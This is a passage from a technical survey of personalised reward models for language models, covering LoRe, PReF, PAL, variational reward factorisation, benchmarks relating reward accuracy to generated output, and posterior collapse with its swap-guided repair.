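LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so each user is a blend, such as 70% of one base function and 30% of another. In their experiments, Bose and colleagues freeze a pretrained reward model that summarises each prompt and response in 4,096 numbers, and learn a linear map from those numbers to the base functions. They fit the map and all the users' blends together, averaging the loss within each user first so that users who supply more comparisons don't count for more. For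 a new user, they freeze the map and fit only the blend.

Treating each user's reward function as a weighted average of base functions keeps estimates from becoming extreme when a user has made few choices, but it also limits which users the model can describe. For any user, the difference in reward between two responses is then a weighted average of the differences on the base functions. If response A scores 2 points higher than response B on one base function and 0.5 points higher on the other, every user the model can describe prefers A, by between 0.5 and 2 points.

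With a single base function, the weight has to be 1 and all users get the same reward. Even if the weights didn't have to sum to one, a single base function couldn't represent users with opposite tastes, because a non-negative weight can strengthen or weaken a preference but never reverse it. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on simulated users who made opposite choices on 37% of the distinct pairs. With one base function, LoRe's held-out accuracy was 51%, about chance. Allowing negative weights raised it to 89%, as did using two base functions instead.

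The second base function helps because it can be the reverse of the first. If one is v and the other −v, a blend with weights w and 1 − w gives (2w − 1)v, which can represent any user from one who likes what v rewards to one who dislikes it. More generally, J + 1 blended base functions can represent the same users as J unrestricted ones, provided that users' tastes stay within some limit. In two dimensions, for example, three base functions form the corners of a triangle, and a large enough triangle contains every user. The restriction therefore requires only one extra base function, though this matters when J is very small.

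According to Eldagla and colleagues, an error in preparing the data affected the accuracies in the original LoRe paper, so the results below come from a later comparison.

### Why a single base function has no fixed meaning

The example at the start used detail and warmth as its base functions, but detail plus warmth and detail minus warmth would give the same predictions with different weights. The pair that differed by (1, −0.5) would then differ by (0.5, 1.5). The first user's weights would change from (1.5, 0.2) to (0.85, 0.65), and the lead would still be 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 1.5 = 1.4. The second user's weights would change from (−1, 1) to (0, −1), and the lead would still be −1.5.

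Under the old description, the second user cares about two qualities, but under the new one, the same user is indifferent to the first and dislikes the second. No record of choices could show which description is right. Any invertible matrix R gives another equivalent description, because multiplying the base functions by R and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves every dot product the same. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this ambiguity could make either the weights or the base functions grow very large during training. Their penalty on the weights discourages such growth, but a pure rotation doesn't change the size of a weight vector, so the penalty does not prevent it.

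A developer therefore can't label base function 3 "formality" and tell a user that they put a weight of 0.6 on it, at least not from the fit alone. Weights from two training runs aren't comparable either. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a suitable R can give a base function any degree of similarity to a named concept without changing any prediction. The complete reward for a given user does keep its meaning, as does the population reward, which is the part that all users share.

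Many sets of directions can describe what PReF learned on Attributes equally well. Shenfeld and colleagues chose one set by extracting the directions along which responses varied most, then asked GPT-4 to name the main ones. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", close to traits they had given the simulated users. LoRe's blends permit fewer equivalent descriptions than unrestricted weights. There is still more than one whenever the shared reward functions, which form the corners of the region of possible blends, can move without leaving any user outside it.

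### More raters, or more choices from each?

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind arrived independently at the same dot product, with weights of either sign. Their main addition is a bound on how far a model's loss on the training data can be from its loss on the whole population. Let m be the number of raters and n the number of choices from each. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with the loss rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap for a given model is at most

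(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

W is the average variation in loss within one rater's choices, and B is the variation in average loss between raters. The bound divides W, but not B, by the number of choices per rater. The table shows the bound for the illustrative values W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| Raters | Choices from each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
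| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

Asking the same hundred people more questions, however many, barely reduces the bound, while spreading 10,000 choices over 10,000 people makes it seven times smaller. Barreto and colleagues conclude that one choice per rater is the best use of a fixed budget, though they accept that this may not be feasible.

That advice needs qualifying for a personalised model, because one choice can't determine several weights or, as the earlier example of the divided population showed, distinguish indifference from disagreement. To apply their bound to new users, Barreto and colleagues treat fitting the weights as part of the model, which requires a separate set of choices from each person. The advice is best read as collecting enough choices from each rater to estimate their weights, then recruiting more raters. A second version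 of the bound, for a model chosen because it fits the training data best, also grows slowly with the range of models considered, so if everyone agrees, a personalised model needs more data for no benefit.

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, adds that the users' weight vectors must together span every direction of reward that could change which response is best. If every user gives detail and warmth equal weight, for example, their choices reveal only the sum of the two, and the model can't learn to tell them apart. Kang studies a system that keeps learning while it serves a finite set of users, and assumes that each user's best response leads the rest by a clear margin. If the weight vectors meet the condition, a simple method that always acts on its current estimate has a bounded total loss, however long it runs. Otherwise, the total loss of every method in a broad class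 grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of time.

To test their architecture, Barreto and colleagues invented users who either like or dislike each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. That gives 8,192 possible users. The model had to learn its own base functions from about 61,000 comparisons, which included the users' choices but not the properties. Given 10 choices from each of 500 new users, it correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices, and accuracy was higher with 30 choices. With 32 or more base functions, accuracy hardly fell as users became more diverse.

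Refitting the last layer of a pooled reward model to each user did no better than the pooled model. So the base functions have to come from training that tracks which user made each choice. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given the same ten choices in a prompt. But these users suit the method unusually well because their rewards are weighted sums of shared properties.

### Users as ideal points

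Another way to describe a taste is by what the person would ideally like. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950 that people choose whichever option lies closer to their ideal point. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, apply this to reward models. A network f maps each prompt and response to a point, and the user has an ideal point a in the same space. In their Model A,

P(A preferred to B) = h(‖f(B) − f(a)‖² − ‖f(A) − f(a)‖²),

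where h is an increasing function such as the logistic. The ideal point is a blend of K shared prototypes, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Fitting a new user means finding the blend while the prototypes and the network stay fixed. Before the user has made any choices, the average blend of the known users serves as a starting point.

Ideal points can address the failure in which a model trained on a preference for short summaries wrote nothing at all. Suppose a user's ideal summary has 150 words. With length measured in hundreds of words, the squared distance from the ideal is 2.25 for an empty summary, 0.25 for one of 100 words and 6.25 for one of 400. The user would choose the 100-word summary over the empty one with probability σ(2.25 − 0.25) = 0.88. The training data would still have to include summaries that the user found too short.

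Reward factorisation can also represent a user's ideal length, provided that its network learns a base function that curves. If L is the length of a response and a is the ideal, the reward −(L − a)² expands to −L² + 2aL − a². The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect comparisons. The other two terms are a weighted sum of the base functions L and L², with weights 2a and −1. The reward is linear in the user's weights, which doesn't limit the shape of the base functions.

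Model A has one ideal point for all prompts. In Model B, each prototype is a function that maps a prompt to an ideal point, and the reward is a dot product instead of a distance. Bose and colleagues show that Model B is a special case of the general factorised form.

Chen and colleagues built simulated users from between two and six personas, such as people interested in art or in mathematics. With many users and comparisons, held-out accuracy approached 100% once the number of prototypes matched the number of personas. In another simulation, extra prototypes reduced accuracy when each user had supplied too few comparisons, and new users needed more comparisons as the number of prototypes grew. On real comparisons of Reddit summaries, modelling different tastes made no real difference to accuracy, which was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

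Chen and colleagues blame the way the data were collected. The annotators followed detailed instructions, and the organisers kept only annotators who agreed with them often enough. A widely used dataset of image comparisons has a similar problem, because users agreed on 94% of the pairs that more than one of them had judged. If instructions determine what counts as better, the choices reflect little personal taste for any method to learn.

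### Keeping track of uncertainty about the weights

PReF, LoRe and PAL each represent a user's preferences with a single best estimate, regardless of how many choices the user has made. Lee and colleagues' Variational Reward Factorization combines factorisation with the distributions used in variational preference learning.

An encoder turns each of the user's comparisons into its own bell curve, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ for each component. The method multiplies the curves together, which gives another bell curve:

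mean = Σ(μᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²), variance = 1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²).

Narrower curves get more weight. If one comparison gives a mean of 1 with a variance of 1, and another gives a mean of −1 with a variance of 4, the combined curve has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.8.

Each base function also has a bell curve in this space. The method measures the Wasserstein distance between the user's curve and each base function's curve, which compares both their means and their widths. It converts these distances into positive weights that sum to one, giving closer base functions more weight. The prior is a mixture of all the base functions' curves instead of one central bell curve, so training pulls users towards tastes the model has already learned from the population. Replacing the mixture with one standard bell curve lowered accuracy on PRISM from 61.8% to 60.2%.

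The last step moves predicted probabilities closer to 0.5 when the base functions disagree. Suppose response A leads by 3 on one base function and trails by 1 on another, and the user's weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The average lead is 1, which would normally give a 0.73 probability that the user prefers A. The weighted variance of the two leads is 4, so the method divides the average by √(1 + π × 4/8), or 1.60, which lowers the probability to 0.65. During training, this reduces the influence of comparisons on which the base functions disagree.

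Lee and colleagues ran all the methods on the same data with a small language model, and the table gives each method's held-out accuracy. PersonalLLM is a collection of responses scored by ten existing reward models, and in this version each simulated user closely follows one of the ten. The PRISM figures are averages over known and new users.

| Method | PersonalLLM, known users | PersonalLLM, new users | PRISM |
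|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 90.3% | 90.5% | 60.1% |
| Variational preference learning | 86.4% | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 88.8% | 89.3% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% | 60.0% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% | unstable |
| Variational Reward Factorization | 95.6% | 95.1% | 61.8% |

PReF does much better than the pooled model for users in its training data but much worse for new users, probably because its unrestricted weights fit the noise in their few choices. The simulated users are blends of ten reward models, which favours methods that assume blends. On PRISM, where the choices come from real people, the best method beats the pooled model by less than two percentage points.

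On PRISM, the new method's lead over its nearest rival was largest, at 1.9 points, when a new user had supplied only one comparison. Its predicted probabilities were also closer to actual frequencies, with an average gap of 0.027 against 0.084 for the pooled model. This gap did not improve on the Reddit summaries with more training data per user.

Both measures of uncertainty can give the same result for different situations. The formula for the variance includes the widths of the individual curves but not the distance between their means, so two comparisons that point in opposite directions produce the same variance as two that agree, if their widths are the same. The cautious prediction step depends only on the weights, so it treats a person known to value two things equally in the same way as a person about whom the model has no information. More choices would resolve the uncertainty only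 for the second person.

### What each version assumes about users

| Method | Numbers that describe a user | Reward linear in the weights? | Same features for everyone? | Fixed for each user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 6 to 8 weights of either sign | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LoRe | Non-negative weights that sum to one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward features | Weights of either sign, 32 in the main comparisons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
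| PAL, Model A | A blend of K prototypes | No, squared distance | Yes | Yes, one ideal point for all prompts |
| PAL, Model B | A blend of K prototypes | Yes | Yes | The blend is fixed; the ideal point varies with the prompt |
| Variational Reward Factorization | A distribution, converted into a blend | Yes, once converted | Yes | Yes, for a given set of comparisons |

Fixed weights are a strong assumption, because the same person may want detail in medical answers and brevity in recipes. The base functions can depend on the prompt, so one could reward detail in medicine and another detail in cooking, and this person would have a positive weight on the first and a negative weight on the second. But each such distinction takes a dimension, and six or eight are soon used up if people's tastes vary by subject. Lee and colleagues leave weights that depend on the prompt to future work.

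Sharing features means that new users can differ from known ones only in how much they care about qualities the model already measures. If nobody in the training data cared about regional spelling, for example, no set of weights can represent a preference for it. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* relaxes this assumption by applying low-rank adaptation jointly to the parameters of all the personal reward models, so they can share structure without all using the same features.

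All the methods also treat a user's choices as evidence about one unchanging taste. The regression that PReF uses for new users doesn't depend on the order of the choices. A person who picked the detailed answer twenty times and later came to prefer short ones would have to make twenty equally clear choices the other way just to bring the weight on detail back to zero.

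## Does a more accurate personal reward model produce better personal answers?

Held-out accuracy measures how well a reward model predicts a user's preferences among existing responses, but users read new responses written by the policy. Studies that measure both accuracy and the quality of the policy's responses have found only a weak link between them, partly because of how the reward is used to generate text.

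### Routes from a reward to a response

The most direct approach is to train one policy that takes the user variable as an input, as Li and colleagues did with P-RLHF. Each new user adds only a short vector, and a personalised reply takes about as much compute as an ordinary one. But changing the reward model requires retraining the policy.

A developer could instead fine-tune a separate policy, or a separate set of added weights, on each user's reward. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, judge this infeasible for large numbers of users, because each user would need their own reinforcement learning run, which can be unstable, and the system would have to manage separate weights for each one.

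The other methods don't change the policy's weights. In best-of-N, the policy generates N drafts and the system returns the one with the highest personal reward. If one draft in ten suits a user, a set of 16 contains at least one suitable draft with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 0.81, and a set of 64 almost always does. The user receives a suitable draft only if the reward model scores it highest. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) found that scoring a set of drafts with an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about as much compute as generating them, so best-of-16 takes roughly as much compute as 32 ordinary replies.

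Reward-guided decoding writes a single response and uses the reward at every step. At each position the system takes the k most probable next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

log π(token) + λ × r(text so far, including the token, z),

where π is the policy's probability and λ sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose one token has probability 0.6 and another 0.3, so their logarithms are −0.51 and −1.20. If the second token's reward is 0.5 higher and λ is 2, the second token wins by 0.31. The weakness is that most reward models learn from finished responses, and their scores for half a sentence may mean little.

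The table also includes a rival that needs no reward model, which is to put some of the user's past choices in the prompt.

| Route | What each new user adds | Work for each reply |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with the user variable as input | A vector | One response |
| Fine-tuning for each user | A training run and a set of weights | One response |
| Best-of-N | A vector | N responses, each scored once |
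| Reward-guided decoding | A vector | One response, with k scores at every token |
| Examples in the prompt | Some saved choices | One response to a longer prompt |

### PReF's test with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-4o, so they tested PReF on people with a form of best-of-N. Their 28 volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF chose the first 15 pairs and estimated the volunteer's weights from the results. (The paper's abstract mentions ten responses per user, but the human study used 15.)

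In the last 15 pairs, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was personalised. To personalise an answer, GPT-4o revised its default many times, each time with randomly chosen traits such as "formal" or "humorous", and PReF's reward picked the revision that best fitted the volunteer. The personalised answers won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). In a breakdown covering 25 participants, some preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

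The result is encouraging because real people made these choices, even though the base functions came entirely from simulated users. But it doesn't isolate the effect of personal taste. Every personalised answer was a second draft compared with a default first draft, so revision alone could explain some of the wins. The volunteers were also a fairly uniform group. If most of them liked confident, concise answers, a single reward for the whole group might have done as well. Testing randomly chosen revisions would have measured the effect of revising, and testing revisions chosen with another volunteer's weights would have shown how much of the gain was personal.

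### Accurate rewards that do not guide the policy

Rezk and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a personal reward model should also show that it changes what a policy writes. They tested several of the methods described above with reward-guided decoding, using reward models of at most half a billion parameters. They left out best-of-N because they consider it too slow.

Their first measure, policy accuracy, still uses existing responses. It is the share of held-out comparisons in which the chosen response has the higher total decoding score, summed over all its tokens. The total includes the policy's own log-probabilities, which can differ by tens of units between two long responses, so a reward model can favour the chosen response by too little to change which total is higher.

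The table gives results for Reddit summaries, where users had one of two opposite tastes in style. The policy has 1.7 billion parameters.

| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Separate small network for each user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Pooled reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| Policy without any reward | – | 64.6% |

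Only LoRe improved on the policy without a reward. That baseline averages log-probabilities over tokens, while the guided scores sum them, so length affects the two differently.

Rezk and colleagues compare the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of methods that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across three policy sizes, τ was between 0.08 and 0.31. At 0.08, the two measures put 54% of pairs in the same order, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

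On PRISM, τ was between 0.17 and 0.29. The pooled model had the highest reward accuracy for new users, at 64.5%, compared with 62.7% for PReF and 60.3% for variational preference learning. But variational preference learning had the highest policy accuracy with the two smallest policies. Its lead of one or two points could easily be chance, because the policy results use only one comparison from each of 139 users.

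### Comparing the output with what users wrote

Policy accuracy doesn't measure whether a policy would write the response it ranks higher. Rezk and colleagues therefore built Pref-LaMP, a benchmark of researchers' abstracts and paper titles. Each comparison pairs an author's own title with the title of a similar paper. After fitting a method to about 49 such comparisons per author, they had the policy write titles for other abstracts and measured how similar these were to the authors' own titles, mainly with ROUGE-1, which counts shared words.

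The best-performing competing method selected eight of the author's past comparisons for their similarity to the current abstract and put them in the prompt. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores out of 100 for four policy sizes.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe reward | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
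| Retrieved examples in the prompt | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

LoRe's reward accuracy was 66% and the pooled model's was 85%, yet their titles scored the same at every policy size, so the rewards may hardly have affected the wording. A variant of LoRe that alternates between updating the weights and the base functions matched the pooled model's 85%, but its titles were worse on average, at 41.1 with the largest policy, and varied greatly between training runs. Across all methods, reward accuracy and ROUGE-1 had a slightly negative correlation.

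Examples in the prompt overtook the rewards at 3 billion parameters, and their lead grew to about three points at 7 billion. Even randomly chosen examples from the same author scored 47.4 at 7 billion, higher than every reward. At half a billion parameters, examples made the titles slightly worse, presumably because a model that small can't make much use of them. Rezk and colleagues also tested P-RLHF, which scored 40.7 at the smallest size, hardly better than no personalisation.

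Part of the gap between accuracy and output quality may come from the benchmark. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can often find the right one by matching topics, without learning anything about the author's style. The abstract also largely determines the title, which leaves little room for taste. The author's earlier titles can help a policy by supplying technical vocabulary as well as revealing a style. The results are strong evidence that held-out accuracy poorly predicts the quality of this kind of output, but weaker evidence that examples capture taste better than vectors do.

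The same experiments show a flaw in some earlier evaluations, which used one reward model both to guide the writing and to judge it. When Rezk and colleagues did this, the pooled reward model scored its own guided titles above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although ROUGE-1 rose by only half a point with the largest policy. Decoding had found text that the reward model scored highly, but those scores gave almost no indication of how closely the text resembled the authors' titles.

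### A benchmark designed to predict results

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Its benchmark has 2,830 questions from people who had described what they needed from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these requirements and one that deliberately did not. For meeting the requirements, human raters gave the first answers about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. The two were closer in general quality, though not equal. The first scored 4.9 to 5.0 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, and the second scored 4.3 to 4.7.

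The most accurate model was also Gemini 3 Flash, which reached 75.94% on questions about lifestyle and personal development and slightly less on the other two subjects. Its input contained the question and the answers but nothing about the user. Its score therefore reflects how often a person's requirements match what most people would want, helped by the small difference in quality between the answers. When its prompt listed the user's requirements, accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. Adding raw user histories to the prompts of general reward models made them less accurate. Using a trained model to convert the histories into a list of likely requirements removed most of this loss and often produced a gain.

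Ma, Gao and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts results by using six general reward models with a small policy. They applied each model through both best-of-16 and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy on the reward. A larger language model then judged whether the answers met each user's requirements. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between benchmark accuracy and these results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Accuracy on the filtered Chatbot Arena and PRISM data from Ryan and colleagues predicted the results less well, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

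Correlations this low, from six models, don't support Ma, Gao and colleagues' claim that their benchmark is a faithful predictor. Their rankings correspond to a Kendall's τ of 0.20 and 0.33, close to the range Rezk and colleagues describe as a crisis. The most accurate reward model produced the best answers by both routes, but the least accurate, which averaged 54%, barely better than guessing, came second by both. Two of the six reward models left the PPO policy worse on average than before training. This may be because the training had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the policy could exploit errors in the reward.

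The two papers' measurements therefore agree more closely than their conclusions do. But Rezk and colleagues compared rewards fitted to individual users, mostly with decoding that scores unfinished text. The six models in the later study used the same reward for every user, so its correlations can't show whether knowing a particular user better leads to better answers for that user.

### Accuracy on the drafts the policy writes

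The more accurate of two reward models can be the worse one to use. Suppose 80% of test pairs differ in some obvious way and 20% differ only in taste. One model is right on 90% of the obvious pairs and 50% of the taste pairs, for an overall accuracy of 82%. Another is right on 75% of each kind. If the policy's drafts are all competent and differ only in taste, the first model chooses between any two at random, while the second chooses correctly about 75% of the time.

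Ma, Zhang and Zhao found a similar result on nine datasets of personal writing tasks, including headlines, tweets and long answers. A 7-billion-parameter policy wrote 64 drafts for each task. An ideal selector, which picked the draft that shared most with the user's own text, kept improving as the number of drafts grew. The best of four general reward models achieved at most 23% of that gain, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets, even though its input included the user's profile. On long answers, the draft it chose from several was never better than a single draft.

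No reward model could match the ideal selector, because some drafts match the user's wording by luck, which can't be predicted. But the same researchers showed that much better selection was possible. They trained a network of about 3 million weights to predict how closely each of the policy's own drafts would match the user's text. Its inputs are internal vectors that the policy has already computed for the question, the profile and the draft, so it scores drafts roughly ten thousand times faster than an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The network beat the general reward models on every dataset, and its results kept improving as the number of drafts increased to 64. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same drafts did even better.

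So accuracy does improve answers when the reward model learns to distinguish between the drafts it will have to choose from. The measure of success was again overlap with the user's writing, and no users judged the results. Training the small network requires examples of that writing, which a record of choices between two responses doesn't provide. When the network guided decoding directly, the single response was usually about as good as the best of two to four drafts, so most of the gain still required writing many drafts.

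### Vectors or written descriptions?

A reward model can also learn about a user from a text description. Ryan and colleagues generate one automatically with SynthesizeMe. A language model is given a prompt and two responses, guesses which one the user chose, and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to wrong guesses and keeps the set that best predicts some of the user's other choices. The language model then uses these explanations to write a short description of the user. Finally, the method selects the most informative past choices as examples. The description and examples form a prompt that any language model can use to judge new responses.

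*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training the reward model to write its own description of what the user wants in each situation. The model bases this description on the user's past choices and the current request, then lists weighted criteria and scores the responses against them. The criteria can therefore change with the situation, unlike a fixed set of weights. Training begins with worked examples from OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model both for predicting correctly and for writing criteria that match the user's known preferences, and a final stage adds harder comparisons.

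The table gives held-out accuracy on Ryan and colleagues' filtered data, from tests that Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, no user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| The same judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Variational preference learning | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
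| Pooled reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, average of 24 evaluations | 75.9% | 68.1% |

SynthesizeMe clearly helps an untrained judge, but it doesn't reliably improve a reward model already trained on this kind of data. In Ryan and colleagues' own tests with a 70-billion-parameter judge, the gain came from the examples. The judge was right on 57.8% of PRISM comparisons with examples alone and 53.8% with the description alone, compared with 54.4% with neither. But with an 8-billion-parameter judge on Chatbot Arena, a description written with instructions from a larger model raised accuracy from 53.7% to 59.2%.

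P-GenRM is the only method in the table that beats the pooled model on both datasets, and part of its advantage seems to come from using each user's own history. The best version averages 16 evaluations based on that history with eight based on similar users. Using only the eight similar users reduced accuracy to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, well below the accuracy of a single evaluation based on the user's own history. Because every evaluation is a piece of generated text, P-GenRM needs a lot of compute to score many drafts and is unsuitable for scoring every token. It can still serve as a reward during training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with it outperformed models of around 70 billion parameters.

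Vectors did better in a test by Shenfeld and colleagues on simulated PRISM users. Answers based on instructions that the real participants had written for an assistant beat unpersonalised answers 62% of the time. Answers from PReF, the vector method, won 77% of the time after five choices and 80% after ten. An AI playing the participants made PReF's training choices, and an AI judge also decided which answers won, so PReF may have learned the role-playing AI's tendencies along with the participants' tastes.

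A user can check a description more easily than a vector, but a readable description can still be inaccurate. PRISM's participants had said at the outset what they wanted from a language model, and Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each generated description strongly matched that statement. With the largest model, 56% of descriptions matched the right person's statement, but about 46% also matched a randomly chosen person's, so many of them would evidently suit almost anyone.

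Descriptions can also be reused with other models, while a vector is useless outside the reward model that defines its components. Ryan and colleagues found that prompts written by one model generally worked in another, and that even those from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model helped GPT-4o-mini. When they ran the whole method on seven models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, accuracy rose in 12 of 14 tests, usually by one to three points. The two exceptions were Gemini 2.5 models on Chatbot Arena, where they were already more accurate than the other models without any information about the user.

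## When does a model ignore the user variable it was given?

A personalised reward model takes a user variable as an input, but training doesn't guarantee that the variable affects its scores. The model can learn to score responses from their text alone, which gives every user the same scores. The system still infers a vector for each new user, so the only visible sign of the failure may be that the model is no more accurate than the pooled model. In variational preference learning, this failure is called posterior collapse. The encoder outputs the same distribution for every user, and the reward model ignores it.

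### Why training can end in collapse

Training can get stuck with a reward model that ignores the user variable z and an encoder that outputs the prior for every user, even if a much better solution exists. The training objective is the fit to the user's choices minus a weighted KL penalty. If the reward model ignores z, the encoder's output doesn't affect the fit, so the best output is the prior, which brings the penalty to zero. If the encoder outputs the prior for everyone, z is random noise. Noise in the reward lowers the average log-probability of the choices, so the objective is highest when the reward model ignores z. Neither network can therefore improve the objective unless the other changes too.

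Sometimes collapse, where the model ignores z, is the best solution to the training objective. In the earlier example, two equally common types of user pick their favoured kind of response with probability 0.9. Knowing the type raises the average log-probability of a choice from −0.69 to −0.33, a benefit of about 0.37, but certainty about the type adds a KL penalty of 0.69. With a penalty weight of 1 and one predicted choice for each draw of z, collapse therefore gives the highest total. With two predicted choices, the benefit rises to 0.74, which slightly exceeds the penalty, so identifying the user gives a higher total than collapse.

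Researchers use far smaller weights on the KL penalty with language models, so the penalty is too weak to explain collapse by itself. Kim and Kim tried weights from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. Even if each of their 1,024 components added one unit to the KL divergence, the penalty at a weight of 3 × 10⁻⁶ would be about 0.003, less than 1% of 0.37.

The model probably starts to ignore the user variable early in training. An untrained encoder outputs noise, so the reward model can improve at once by relying on it less. When that reliance reaches zero, fitting the data no longer trains the encoder, and even a very weak penalty can push its output to the prior. Kim and Kim's training curves are consistent with this account. The encoder's means and log-variances carried some signal at first, then drifted to zero, their value under the prior.

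Noisy choices make collapse more likely because they make the user variable less useful. If each type picks its favoured response with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the benefit of knowing the type falls from 0.37 to 0.02 per choice. Sparse choices have a similar effect because they leave the type uncertain. With only one earlier choice, the benefit in the 0.9 example falls to 0.22.

A strong reward model is more likely to ignore the user variable z because it can fit the training choices without it. Kim and Kim point out that the model already receives the full prompt and response. If each comparison comes from only one person, as in PRISM, a large network can even memorise which response won.

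*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* also uses the term "posterior collapse", but for a different fault, in which invalid numbers appear and break training. A model that ignores its user variable trains smoothly and produces plausible scores.

### Creating an opposite user

Kim and Kim (ICLR 2026) devised a direct test of whether an encoder responds to a user's choices. They swap the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons, which creates an imaginary user with the opposite preferences. They then run the encoder on both versions and measure how far apart its two outputs are.

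On Pets, the simulated dataset about favourite animals, the encoder trained with Llama-3.2 3B learned to distinguish a user from an opposite user who reversed every choice. The opposite user's mean was close to the original user's mean with its sign reversed, while the log-variance hardly changed. This makes sense because reversing every choice reverses the direction of the evidence but not its amount. With Llama-3.1 8B, the differences in both the mean and the log-variance shrank to zero during training, so the encoder no longer distinguished the two users.

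The 8-billion-parameter result is not fully explained. On Pets, variational preference learning with this model averaged 75% accuracy, compared with 61% for the pooled model. Either the plotted run was worse than the runs behind the average, or some information about users still reached the model.

### Active dimensions

A second measure counts the components of the user variable that differ between users. Kim and Kim call a component active if the encoder's mean for it has a variance above 0.005 across the evaluation data. If no component is active, the encoder produces nearly the same means for every user.

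By this measure, variational preference learning had no active dimensions on the simulated users of UltraFeedback-P when there were four user types. This was true at all three penalty weights and on both Llama models. At the middle weight, the method's accuracy with the 3-billion-parameter model was 57.03%, compared with 57.07% for the pooled model.

With two types, about 88% of the dimensions were active at the same weight, but accuracy was 62.37%, compared with 62.25% for the pooled model, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. So a user variable can be active without improving accuracy. When Kim and Kim gave the four-type model only two to four comparisons per user, 31% of the dimensions were active and accuracy again matched the pooled model's.

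One possible explanation is that the encoder captured which prompts and responses appeared in each user's context, rather than which responses the user chose. Each simulated user's context contains a different random selection of prompts and responses, so the means can vary between users even if the encoder ignores their choices. The label swap would detect this, because it changes the choices but not the texts. Kim and Kim report the swap only for Pets, so this explanation remains untested.

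The share of active dimensions didn't rise or fall steadily with the penalty weight either. In the two-type runs with the smaller model, it was 0% at the lowest weight, 88% at the middle one and 14% at the highest. If the penalty were the main cause of collapse, the lowest weight should have kept the most dimensions active.

### Were the data the same as in 2024?

Variational preference learning scored about 75% with two types in the original 2024 experiments. The lower score of 62% may reflect a different dataset rather than a failure to replicate. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all types agreed, leaving about 4,000 pairs per type in the two-type version and 7,500 in the four-type version. Kim and Kim describe no such filter, and their four-type dataset is exactly twice the size of their two-type one (111,272 training samples against 55,636), as one would expect if every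 type judged the same pairs, whether or not they agreed.

If both types of user judge every pair, a pooled model can match only half of the choices on pairs where they disagree. Its overall score of 62.25% therefore also implies that the types agree on at least 24.5% of the pairs.

The 2024 and 2026 scores therefore can't be compared directly, and the new results don't refute the old ones. But on the larger and apparently unfiltered dataset used in 2026, which is closer to what a developer would collect, the method did no better than ignoring users.

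### Swap-guided preference learning

Kim and Kim's repair, swap-guided preference learning, has three components.

The first is an extra training loss that encourages the encoder to treat opposite users as mirror images:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η × ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)).

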